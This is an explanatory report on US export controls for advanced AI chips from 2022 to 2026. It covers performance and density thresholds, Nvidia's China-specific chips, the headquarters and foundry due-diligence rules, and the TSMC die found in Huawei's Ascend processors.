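# US export controls on advanced AI chips and the fight against smuggling, from the 2023 rules to the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule

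## What are US export controls on AI chips?

US export controls on AI chips are rules that require sellers to get the government's permission before sending the most powerful AI processors, or computers that contain them, to certain countries and companies. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It issued its first general rule for AI chips in October 2022 and has revised it repeatedly since. The rules affect Nvidia most, because most AI developers use its chips. They also cover chips from AMD, a smaller US rival.

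### Chips, servers and the companies in between

An AI chip is a processor that carries out thousands of calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for video games. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers using large amounts of text or images, and running it means using those numbers to process each user's request. For a large model, either task takes more computing power and memory than one chip has.

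Data centers therefore buy the chips in servers. An AI server commonly holds eight chips with very fast links between them, and slower network cables connect the servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, eight to a server, which makes 256 servers. Running the finished model takes fewer. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek spreads the model over four servers, 32 chips in all, just to read in users' prompts. So a few servers are useful for running a model, but training one like V3 takes hundreds, and their chips must exchange data quickly enough to work as one machine.

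Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, and other companies package and test them. Server makers then build the chips into servers, which they sell to data center operators directly or through distributors. The operator is often a cloud company that rents out computing power to users who never own the chips.

Chips can be invoiced in one country and shipped to another. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told investors it had $10.1 billion in revenue from customers that invoice in Singapore in one quarter of 2025, but that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". Nvidia added that US-based customers accounted for 99 percent of the controlled data center revenue it billed there. Large Singapore revenue is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, and outsiders can infer very little from it about where the chips are.

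### The legal machinery

The legal authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Act empowers the president to regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy, and directs the president to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. For nearly a quarter of a century before the Act, the system rested on emergency powers. BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and chairs a process in which the Departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part.

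The regulations center on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them are in 4A090. Sellers of listed goods need a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular export, only for some countries, recipients and uses. Most trade in listed goods doesn't require one, but AI chips are an exception. In 2020, US companies sent $22.6 billion worth of listed goods to China, and BIS required licenses for only 2.1 percent of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

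Where a license is needed, BIS judges the application under a policy it has already announced. It may presume approval, decide case by case, or presume denial, which is a strong default but still lets BIS approve a particular sale. From late 2023, it presumed approval for most sales of AI chips to non-Chinese buyers in countries such as Saudi Arabia, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). There are also license exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the shipment meets set conditions. At first, BIS left very few exceptions for AI chips. They allowed a company to repair equipment it had lawfully exported, update the software on it, or ship to US government agencies.

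The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations rather than exports of particular products. It covers companies, universities and laboratories that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its partner agencies have reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of those agencies adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Sellers need a license to supply a listed organisation, even with many ordinary goods. The list applies only to the organisations named on it, whereas a country-wide control on a product applies to every buyer in that country. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was on the list when it sold its phone business Honor to a consortium tied to the Chinese government in November 2020. BIS did not list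 Honor, which resumed licensing US technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Most AI chips come out of a factory in Taiwan, so a chip could travel from there to Shanghai without ever having been in the United States. The foreign direct product rule deals with this. Under it, US controls cover a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020, cutting the company off from chips that any factory, TSMC included, made with US-controlled tools. The October 2022 version reaches a foreign-made chip when three conditions hold:

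- the chip is powerful enough for entry 3A090;
- its maker relied on the specified US technology, software or equipment;
- the seller knows that the chip, or a product containing it, is going to China.

Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools or software, so the second condition excludes very little.

### From California to Malaysia to China

If a company in California sells a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips to a distributor in Malaysia, the sale is an export. If the distributor then sells the server to a data center company in the next town, that is an in-country transfer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. If the data center company then ships the server to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) describes as a shipment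 "from one foreign country to another". The US claims authority over the last two transactions even if no American is involved, because its regulations still cover the goods after they are exported and bind foreign persons too.

The sale to Shenzhen has needed a license since October 2022, and BIS would almost certainly refuse one for an H100. For years, the sale to Malaysia needed no license in practice unless a party to it had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In November 2026 BIS began to require a license for Malaysia as well, with an exclusion for US-headquartered buyers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

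Diversion is when the first sale was lawful but someone later sends the server on to China without the required license. Smuggling is a wider term that also covers restricted chips shipped illegally from the United States directly to China. Whether the Californian seller shares the blame depends on what it knew. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, "knowledge" includes knowing that a violation is likely to occur, and a firm is treated as knowing whatever any one of its employees knows. Even so, a seller who asked few questions is much harder to prosecute than one who falsified the paperwork.

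Renting fits none of the three categories. If the Malaysian data center keeps the server and a Chinese company uses it over the internet, only data crosses a border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The controls first covered this kind of use, called remote access, with the rule of November 2026.

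### What the controls are for

BIS gave its reasons in the preamble to the October 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, to run autonomous systems for jamming and radar, and to design and test weapons, nuclear and hypersonic ones among them. It also cited AI surveillance of citizens without regard for human rights. As for why the rule covers private companies as well as the army, BIS pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. The policy makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in a restricted use. (BIS made that argument about chipmaking tools, but it applies to the chips just as well.)

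The second aim is to preserve the US lead in AI. The Congressional Research Service describes US policy as an effort to sustain the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three strategic rationales. The controls should deny China advanced AI chips, keep it from obtaining or making substitutes, and limit US companies' losses by letting them keep selling weaker chips there. The third rationale is in tension with the first because BIS has to set a limit on which chips stay legal, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will design a chip to fall just under it, as happened within weeks.

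### The October 2022 rule

The US first restricted Nvidia before it issued a general rule. In August 2022 the company disclosed that the restrictions had put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China at risk, according to Fortune (2023). On 7 October BIS released the general rule, which created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send any item they cover to China, with a presumption of denial. The rule's chip provisions took effect on 21 October.

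A chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached two thresholds at once. One was for performance:

operations per second (in trillions) × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

Chips work faster on short numbers than on long ones, and multiplying the speed by the bit length makes the results roughly comparable. BIS gave the example of a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones, which scores 4,800 either way (600 × 8 or 300 × 16). If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS later named this measure total processing performance (TPP). The other threshold was a data transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second, added up over all of a chip's connections to other chips except ordinary working memory. BIS used the highest value the manufacturer advertised for both figures.

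The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment, required licenses to ship many goods for Chinese supercomputers, and applied a broad version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS expected the new chip requirements to add about 1,600 license applications a year.

A chip below either threshold escaped 3A090, and Nvidia chose to go below the second, on chip-to-chip speed. Its A800 was an A100 with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reported that a spokesperson had told Reuters the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". At least two major server makers soon offered it on Chinese websites. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with a deeper cut, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. (The Congressional Research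 Service gives 600 to 400 for both chips, which fits only the A800.) Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI.

Slower links lengthen training, because chips that are training a model together constantly exchange results. Skilled engineers can reduce the delay. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek worked around the H800's slower links. The company avoided splitting single calculations across chips during training, since that needs the fastest links, and fitted each server with eight high-speed network cards to make up some of the loss. This took extra effort, but DeepSeek still trained V3. DeepSeek is unusually capable, so other companies may have lost more. BIS came to think that chips like these could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET quotes it, and dropped the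 data-speed threshold in October 2023.

### Main steps, October 2022 to November 2026

The entries up to August 2025 follow the chronology of the Congressional Research Service.

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the first general rule on AI chips for China.
- January 2023: BIS extends the rule to Macau.
- 17 October 2023: BIS announces new chip thresholds and license requirements for more countries, in force from 17 November.
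- October 2024: BIS opens its validated end-user program, which approves trusted buyers in advance, to data centers abroad.
- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and extends US controls to more foreign-made goods.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide.
- January 2025: BIS adds due diligence rules for companies that make and package chips.
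- April 2025: Nvidia discloses that it needs a license to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it designed for that market.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China.
- 15 January 2026: BIS publishes a new policy for reviewing license applications, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers Nvidia's H200.
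- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau need a license wherever they are, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.
- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

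## Which chips did the October 2023 rules restrict, and for whom?

On 17 October 2023 BIS expanded the chip controls it had issued a year earlier to cover more chips, 43 more countries, and companies based in China wherever they buy. Most of the changes took effect on 17 November. Wiley Rein's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) describes two other measures from the same day: a rule on chipmaking equipment, and Entity List additions covering two Chinese developers of advanced chips and eleven of their subsidiaries. The listings applied at once. Companies had asked for longer notice of new rules, but BIS kept the delay to about 30 days because Chinese buyers could use a longer one to stockpile.

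### Why BIS replaced data speed with density

BIS dropped the data-speed threshold because it had judged chips with slowed links, such as Nvidia's A800 and H800, to be nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. Removing the threshold was enough to bring both chips under control because they already scored above 4,800 for computing power.

(In one reply to a public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the data-speed test. The new text of 3A090 doesn't contain one, and CSET also treats the test as gone. A separate entry for much weaker chips, 3A991, does still have one.)

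With the test gone, a buyer could get around the rule another way, by using a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring under 4,800, to get the same total computing power. BIS could have lowered the threshold to 1,600 for all chips, but as CSET points out, that would also have caught discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming cards, which the government did not want to control. Instead, BIS added a measure of computing power per square millimetre of chip. Chips with newer designs, made in newer factories, score high on it. An old chip scores low even if it is large, and training a model on it costs more because it uses more energy for the same work.

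### How to score a chip

BIS defined total processing performance (TPP) more tightly than its 2022 measure, after commenters complained that the industry has no agreed meaning for "operation". The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores.

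BIS counts only a chip's speed on dense data. Nvidia often advertises the speed on "sparse" data, where the chip skips the zeros, and that speed is typically double the one BIS counts.

The second measure is:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that factories generally use at 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official said at a briefing in November 2023 that the caches on a logic die count towards the area and separate stacks of memory don't. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding memory stacks or cheap silicon from an older process.

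With these two numbers, a data center chip falls under one of two parts of 3A090:

- **3A090.a:** TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b:** TPP of 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to just under 5.92.

BIS wrote 3A090.a to cover the chips that worried it most, and 3A090.b to cover less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models.

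The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If an Nvidia H100, which scores about 15,800, were cut into four equal chips, each would score about 3,960, under the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19, and all four would fall under 3A090.a. Ten equal chips would avoid 3A090.a because each would score just under 1,600, but the buyer would have to link all ten to match one H100, and the chips would lose some of their speed to the links.

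According to CSET, the scores apply to a circuit board as a whole, so manufacturers can't get around the thresholds by putting several weak chips on one board. The rules also control servers based on the chips inside them. A commenter asked BIS to exempt computers that happen to contain a single 3A090 chip, but BIS refused, reasoning that companies could then avoid the controls by building chips into bigger products.

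### Four Nvidia chips

The speeds here are Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic on dense data. TPP is the speed times 16, and density is TPP divided by the area.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Logic area (mm²) | TPP | Density | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 989 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 330 | 609 | 5,280 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with an exception |
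| H20 | 148 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | outside 3A090 |

The H100's total processing performance is more than three times the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a. The A800 exceeds that threshold by only 4 percent, but its performance density is also slightly above 5.92, so it meets both tests in 3A090.a.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the new rules came out. It has the same area of silicon as the H100 but only about 15 percent of the computing power. Because the area stayed the same, the density fell by as much as the TPP did. Checking the H20 against each line gives:

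- 3A090.a, first test: TPP is 2,368, below 4,800.
- 3A090.a, second test: TPP is above 1,600, but density is 2.9, below 5.92.
- 3A090.b, first test: density is above 1.6, but TPP is 32 points short of 2,400.
- 3A090.b, second test: TPP is above 1,600, but density is below 3.2.

The H20 stays under the density limit because its die is large. A chip with its TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of modern silicon to keep its density under 3.2, so Nvidia couldn't have sold the same computing power on a small, cheap die. A chip with a TPP just above 2,400 would have needed a density under 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres. That is nearly two H100s' worth of silicon for less than a sixth of one H100's computing power. The density rule made legal chips for China weaker and wasteful to manufacture.

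The October 2023 rules limited only a chip's arithmetic performance. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on the standard H100, and reads it at about 4 terabytes per second rather than 3.35. Its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, which matches the H100 and is more than double the H800's speed. Nvidia could offer that speed again because BIS had stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict. The H20 is a poor substitute for an H100 in training large models. But when a trained model generates answers, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 performs far closer to the H100 than its total processing performance (TPP) suggests. BIS did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025.

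### Gaming cards and the notification exception

BIS excluded chips from 3A090 if they have a TPP below 4,800 and their makers did not design or market them for data centers, regardless of density. For example, a gaming card with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 8 can go to China without a license under 3A090. A data center chip with the same TPP and density falls under 3A090.a, and BIS would almost certainly deny it a license.

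According to CSET, a chip counts as a data center chip if its maker included features specific to data centers, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, or advertised it for data centers in press releases or data sheets. Because the test is based on what the maker does, filling a server room with gaming cards doesn't change their status.

The RTX 4090 is a gaming card above the 4,800 threshold, so 3A090 covers it. For such cards, and for the data center chips in 3A090.b, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A seller with a written purchase order from China notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipping. BIS reviews the sale with the other export control agencies and tells the seller whether it may use the exception. One notice covers all the shipments under an order. The exception is never available for military buyers or uses, and it doesn't override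 the Entity List.

CSET calls this exception an expedited license and notes that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would apply. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, but only 200 additional license applications from the whole rule. Officials would therefore see individual sales of these weaker chips to China mainly through the notifications. The H20 was below even the 3A090.b thresholds, so Nvidia didn't have to send a notice for it.

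BIS required the same notice for sales to Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. Sales to the rest of the newly covered countries required no notice, even when the buyer was Chinese. By CSET's reading of the rules, a subsidiary of the Chinese search company Baidu could buy RTX 4090s in Vietnam without notice to BIS.

In April 2024 BIS issued corrections that split the NAC license exception in two without changing the performance thresholds. NAC continued to cover sales that required notice to BIS, chiefly those to China and other arms-embargoed countries. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covered the sales that didn't require notice.

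### Which countries

Before October 2023, the chip controls applied to China and Macau. The new rules covered 44 countries, including China, plus Macau. BIS combined three existing groups: countries it controls for national security reasons (Country Group D:1), countries of concern over missile technology (D:4) and arms-embargoed countries (D:5). It then removed countries that also belonged to either of two friendlier groups, which excluded Israel and Cyprus. Most of the additions are in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia.

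BIS wanted to make diversion harder, especially through countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI. CSET found that, among the added countries, Chinese researchers wrote AI papers most often with colleagues in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. But the borrowed country groups fit that purpose only roughly. They include countries with few data centers and leave out Malaysia, where a distributor could keep buying H100s without a license unless a Chinese company was involved.

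The outcome of a license application depends on both the destination and the buyer. Most of these H100 examples come from CSET, and the German buyer is added for comparison.

| Buyer | License needed? | BIS's starting position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company in China | Yes | Denial |
| Subsidiary of Alibaba (Chinese) in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Denial |
| Subsidiary of OVHcloud (French) in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Approval |
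| Subsidiary of Tencent (Chinese) in Germany | Yes | Case by case |
| German company in Germany | No | None |

For the French company in Saudi Arabia, the license requirement delayed the sale more than it prevented it. It mostly let BIS learn about the sale and attach conditions before the chips left.

BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to any of the first four buyers needs the same license as one shipped from California. To accommodate supply chains, BIS also let companies based outside the covered countries assemble, test and distribute these chips at their sites inside them without a license until the end of 2025. The finished products had to be for use elsewhere, and not by a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Under those conditions, a Taiwanese server maker could keep assembling servers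 at a plant in Vietnam.

Exporters also had to start printing the classification, 3A090.a or 3A090.b, on the commercial invoice. BIS wanted foreign companies to know when they had received a controlled chip. The label makes it harder for a reseller who has seen the invoice to claim not to have known the chip was controlled.

### The headquarters rule

The Alibaba and Tencent rows come from what lawyers call the headquarters rule. BIS had seen credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers outside China. A control based only on destination would not stop this, because the chips can be shipped to a city such as Frankfurt and used there.

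Under the new rule, a seller needs a license to ship the chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a company that is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. According to CSET, this was the first time BIS had used the location of a buyer's headquarters to stop companies getting around a control. CSET says the rule covers purchasers and intermediaries as well as final users, so a Chinese-owned distributor in Malaysia triggers the requirement even if it plans to sell the servers to a Malaysian bank.

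The notification exception can override the headquarters rule for 3A090.b chips and powerful gaming cards, so the Baidu subsidiary could get RTX 4090s but not H100s.

The rule depends heavily on what the seller knows about the buyer. A seller can easily recognise Tencent as Chinese, but may struggle to trace the owners of a six-month-old Singapore company with a local director and no website through several layers of holding companies. BIS seems to have understood the problem, because it asked the public how to define a headquarters and whether sellers could get the information needed to identify a buyer's parent.

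The October 2023 rules didn't stop Chinese companies from renting H100s in data centers belonging to American or other non-Chinese cloud companies, as CSET pointed out at the time. BIS had asked for comments on such rentals, including whether a cloud company could tell that a customer was training a large AI model.

### Chips that fit the lines

Companies had already objected that the 2022 rule affected ordinary products. One commenter warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it acted alone, alienated its allies and restricted sales of consumer technology worldwide. The 2023 thresholds strengthened this complaint. CSET reviewed more than 100 chips and concluded that the new criteria covered fast gaming chips and weaker data center chips as well as those developers need for the most advanced models.

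BIS responded with a carve-out for chips not meant for data centers and a notification exception. It said the carve-out was meant to keep the controls from catching more and more of these chips over time, and it invited suggestions for a better definition. I think this only partly works, because the carve-out has a fixed ceiling.

The threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP) is fixed, while each generation of gaming cards gets faster. Nvidia responded by again designing a chip to fall below the threshold, the RTX 4090 D, which it released for China in December 2023. The chip has about 11 percent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, which puts its TPP near 4,700.

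The other objection is that a manufacturer can work out from any published limit exactly what it may sell. Nvidia had already designed the A800 and H800, the H20 and the RTX 4090 D to fit within such limits. This broke no rule, and the US government had reasons to want Nvidia to keep some sales in China.

BIS replied that it would review the controls regularly, including the numerical parameters, which it accepted might need re-evaluating over time. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut line so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the next day. In practice, restrictions took much longer. The A800 was on the market for about a year before the new rules stopped it, and the H20 for longer than that.

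BIS also asked for ideas that don't depend on a performance threshold. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly with each other but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the product. Each chip would prove it belonged to the set with a cryptographic signature, using a key locked in tamper-proof hardware. A customer could train small and medium-sized models on one of these products, but couldn't join hundreds of them to train a very large one. BIS proposed that such products could be exempt from 3A090 and 4A090, and asked companies how long they would take to develop, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them.

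## How did the US respond to Chinese chips made in foreign factories?

The H20 is an American design, but a Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foundry outside China to make it. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC is the largest. The foreign direct product rule already formally covered orders for Huawei and for any 3A090 chip bound for China. But to apply the rule, a foundry had to know how powerful the finished chip would be and who would end up with it, and it relied largely on the customer for that information.

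### The TSMC die in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a TSMC die inside. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency-mining hardware supplier Bitmain. Sophgo had ordered a chip from TSMC whose design matched the one in Huawei's processor, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*.

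TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or finer that could be used for AI (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo and several linked companies on the Entity List, in a batch of 27 names (South China Morning Post, *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, 2025).

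The companies deny wrongdoing. Huawei said it had never brought the 910B to market, and TSMC said it had delivered nothing to Huawei after September 2020. Sophgo said it had given TSMC evidence that it was not involved, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. In a 2026 letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China alleges that Sophgo is a Huawei front company that ordered the wafers as if for its own products. The physical evidence has also grown. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in multiple samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

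TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of the dies. The committee, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, values the order at roughly $500 million worth of wafers. Those estimates imply about $170 per die. Each 910C contains two compute dies, so 3 million could make at most 1.5 million processors, in addition to whatever Huawei can get from Chinese factories.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, and twice $500 million is $1 billion, so the reported figure looks more like the legal ceiling than a forecast. BIS has settled for very different fractions of that ceiling:

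- In 2023 Seagate, a maker of hard disks, agreed to pay $300 million for shipping $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, about a quarter of their value.
- In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, settled for $252.5 million over shipments worth about $126 million, as Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports. That is twice their value.

At Seagate's rate, TSMC would owe under $140 million. The Commerce Department typically opens such cases with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates, values and penalty calculation and gives the company 30 days to respond, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still described the penalty as "potential", and BIS does not appear to have announced one by early December.

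### What the foundry could not see

In October 2023, BIS had given foundries a warning sign to look for. A product that would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a license. The foundry had to investigate and, if it couldn't settle its doubts, ask BIS.

BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) why this had not worked. Foundries had no guidance for chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, even though such chips can meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have a different company package it into something much more powerful. Even a foundry that did the packaging itself might have a contract that barred it from reading the design file, which is a poor guide to performance anyway.

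BIS concluded that it should rely on facts that companies in the supply chain can check themselves. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the company that packages a chip can estimate how many transistors it contains.

### Restricting the memory

Before it changed the rules for foundries, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the logic die in the same package. In December 2024, BIS added a third part to entry 3A090, 3A090.c, which covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

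This memory limits how fast a chip can run a model. In the simplest case, a chip has to read the whole model from memory for each word or piece of a word it writes. If the model takes up 80 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, as the H20's does, the chip can read the model 50 times a second. With memory a tenth as fast, it could read the model only five times a second, no matter how good its logic die was.

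Memory also limits how many chips a company can finish:

finished chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

If a processor needs two dies and eight memory stacks, a company with 3 million dies has enough for 1.5 million processors. But if it has only 4 million stacks, it can finish just 500,000, leaving 2 million dies unused. Restricting memory is therefore useful even against a company that already has the dies. There are also few suppliers to monitor. The House Select Committee on China names Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the three global leaders in memory.

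BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with the memory controls, so Chinese buyers had about four weeks to stock up. TechInsights found an older type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, in Huawei's 910C. That is consistent with Huawei using up old stock, though a teardown can't show when it bought the memory. The controls also didn't cover memory inside a finished chip that was legal to sell, as the H20 was at the time.

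Much of the same rule dealt with chipmaking equipment. It also clarified that license keys for chip design software fall under the same controls as the software, which matters to Chinese companies that design chips with American tools.

### How the foundry test works

BIS published the due-diligence rule on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Lawyers call it the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It applies to foundries and to the companies that package and test chips for others, and it reverses the starting point. They must assume that an advanced chip is restricted until one of a few specific facts shows otherwise. The test runs like this:

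1. **Process.** Is this a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one? If not, the presumption doesn't apply.
2. **Presumption.** If it is, the foundry or packager must treat it as a 3A090.a chip designed or marketed for data centers, whatever the customer says about it. Unless one of the next three answers is yes, it needs a license to ship the chip, even to a country where Nvidia could freely sell an H100.
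3. **Approved designer.** Is the designer on BIS's approved list? The first version had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, and MediaTek of Taiwan.
4. **Authorized designer.** If not, is the designer based in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, with no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country? It must also agree to give the foundry information for BIS.
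5. **Transistor count.** If neither applies, does the finished package hold fewer than 30 billion transistors? The foundry can attest to this if it does the packaging. Otherwise one of 24 approved packagers can.

A company estimates the count by multiplying the area of each advanced die by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. If a process fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die has about 27 billion and passes, but a package containing two of them has about 54 billion and fails. Counting the dies together deals with the trick BIS had described, in which a buyer orders small dies and combines them elsewhere.

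The test is crude, since a large networking chip with no use in AI would fail it if its designer were on neither list. But a foundry no longer has to judge the performance of a design it may not be allowed to read. For an order like Sophgo's, the test would have stopped at step 5. Because a Chinese company cannot be an approved or authorized designer, TSMC would have needed either a license or a trusted count of everything in the finished package.

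BIS keeps companies with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country off both lists because they could face "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. Authorized designers get more scrutiny than approved ones. For each authorized designer, the foundry fills in a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The foundry also reports to BIS every quarter which chips it made for the designer and how many. The approved packagers included TSMC, which the Commerce Department had ordered two months earlier to stop some of its shipments to China.

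### Doubt about the license requirement

The due-diligence rule defined when foundries had to treat a chip as restricted, but the worldwide license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued days earlier. After BIS said on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, it was no longer clear whether a foundry still needed a license to send a presumed AI chip to, for example, Singapore.

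In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the part that made it work. BIS had issued guidance on other gaps in May and June 2026 but not on this one. Warren pointed out that the June document's file name had originally begun with "fdd", apparently for Foundry Due Diligence, and that BIS later changed it. House lawmakers had also pressed the issue in a June letter, warning that controls open to evasion through foundry orders "offer no meaningful protection to American national security" (Nellis, 2026).

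However, some evidence suggests the rule was still in effect. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August that foundries including TSMC had, to the committee's knowledge, followed the rule since it took effect. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval, which would have been pointless if the rule were no longer in effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in July that a manufacturer that supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be breaking US rules.

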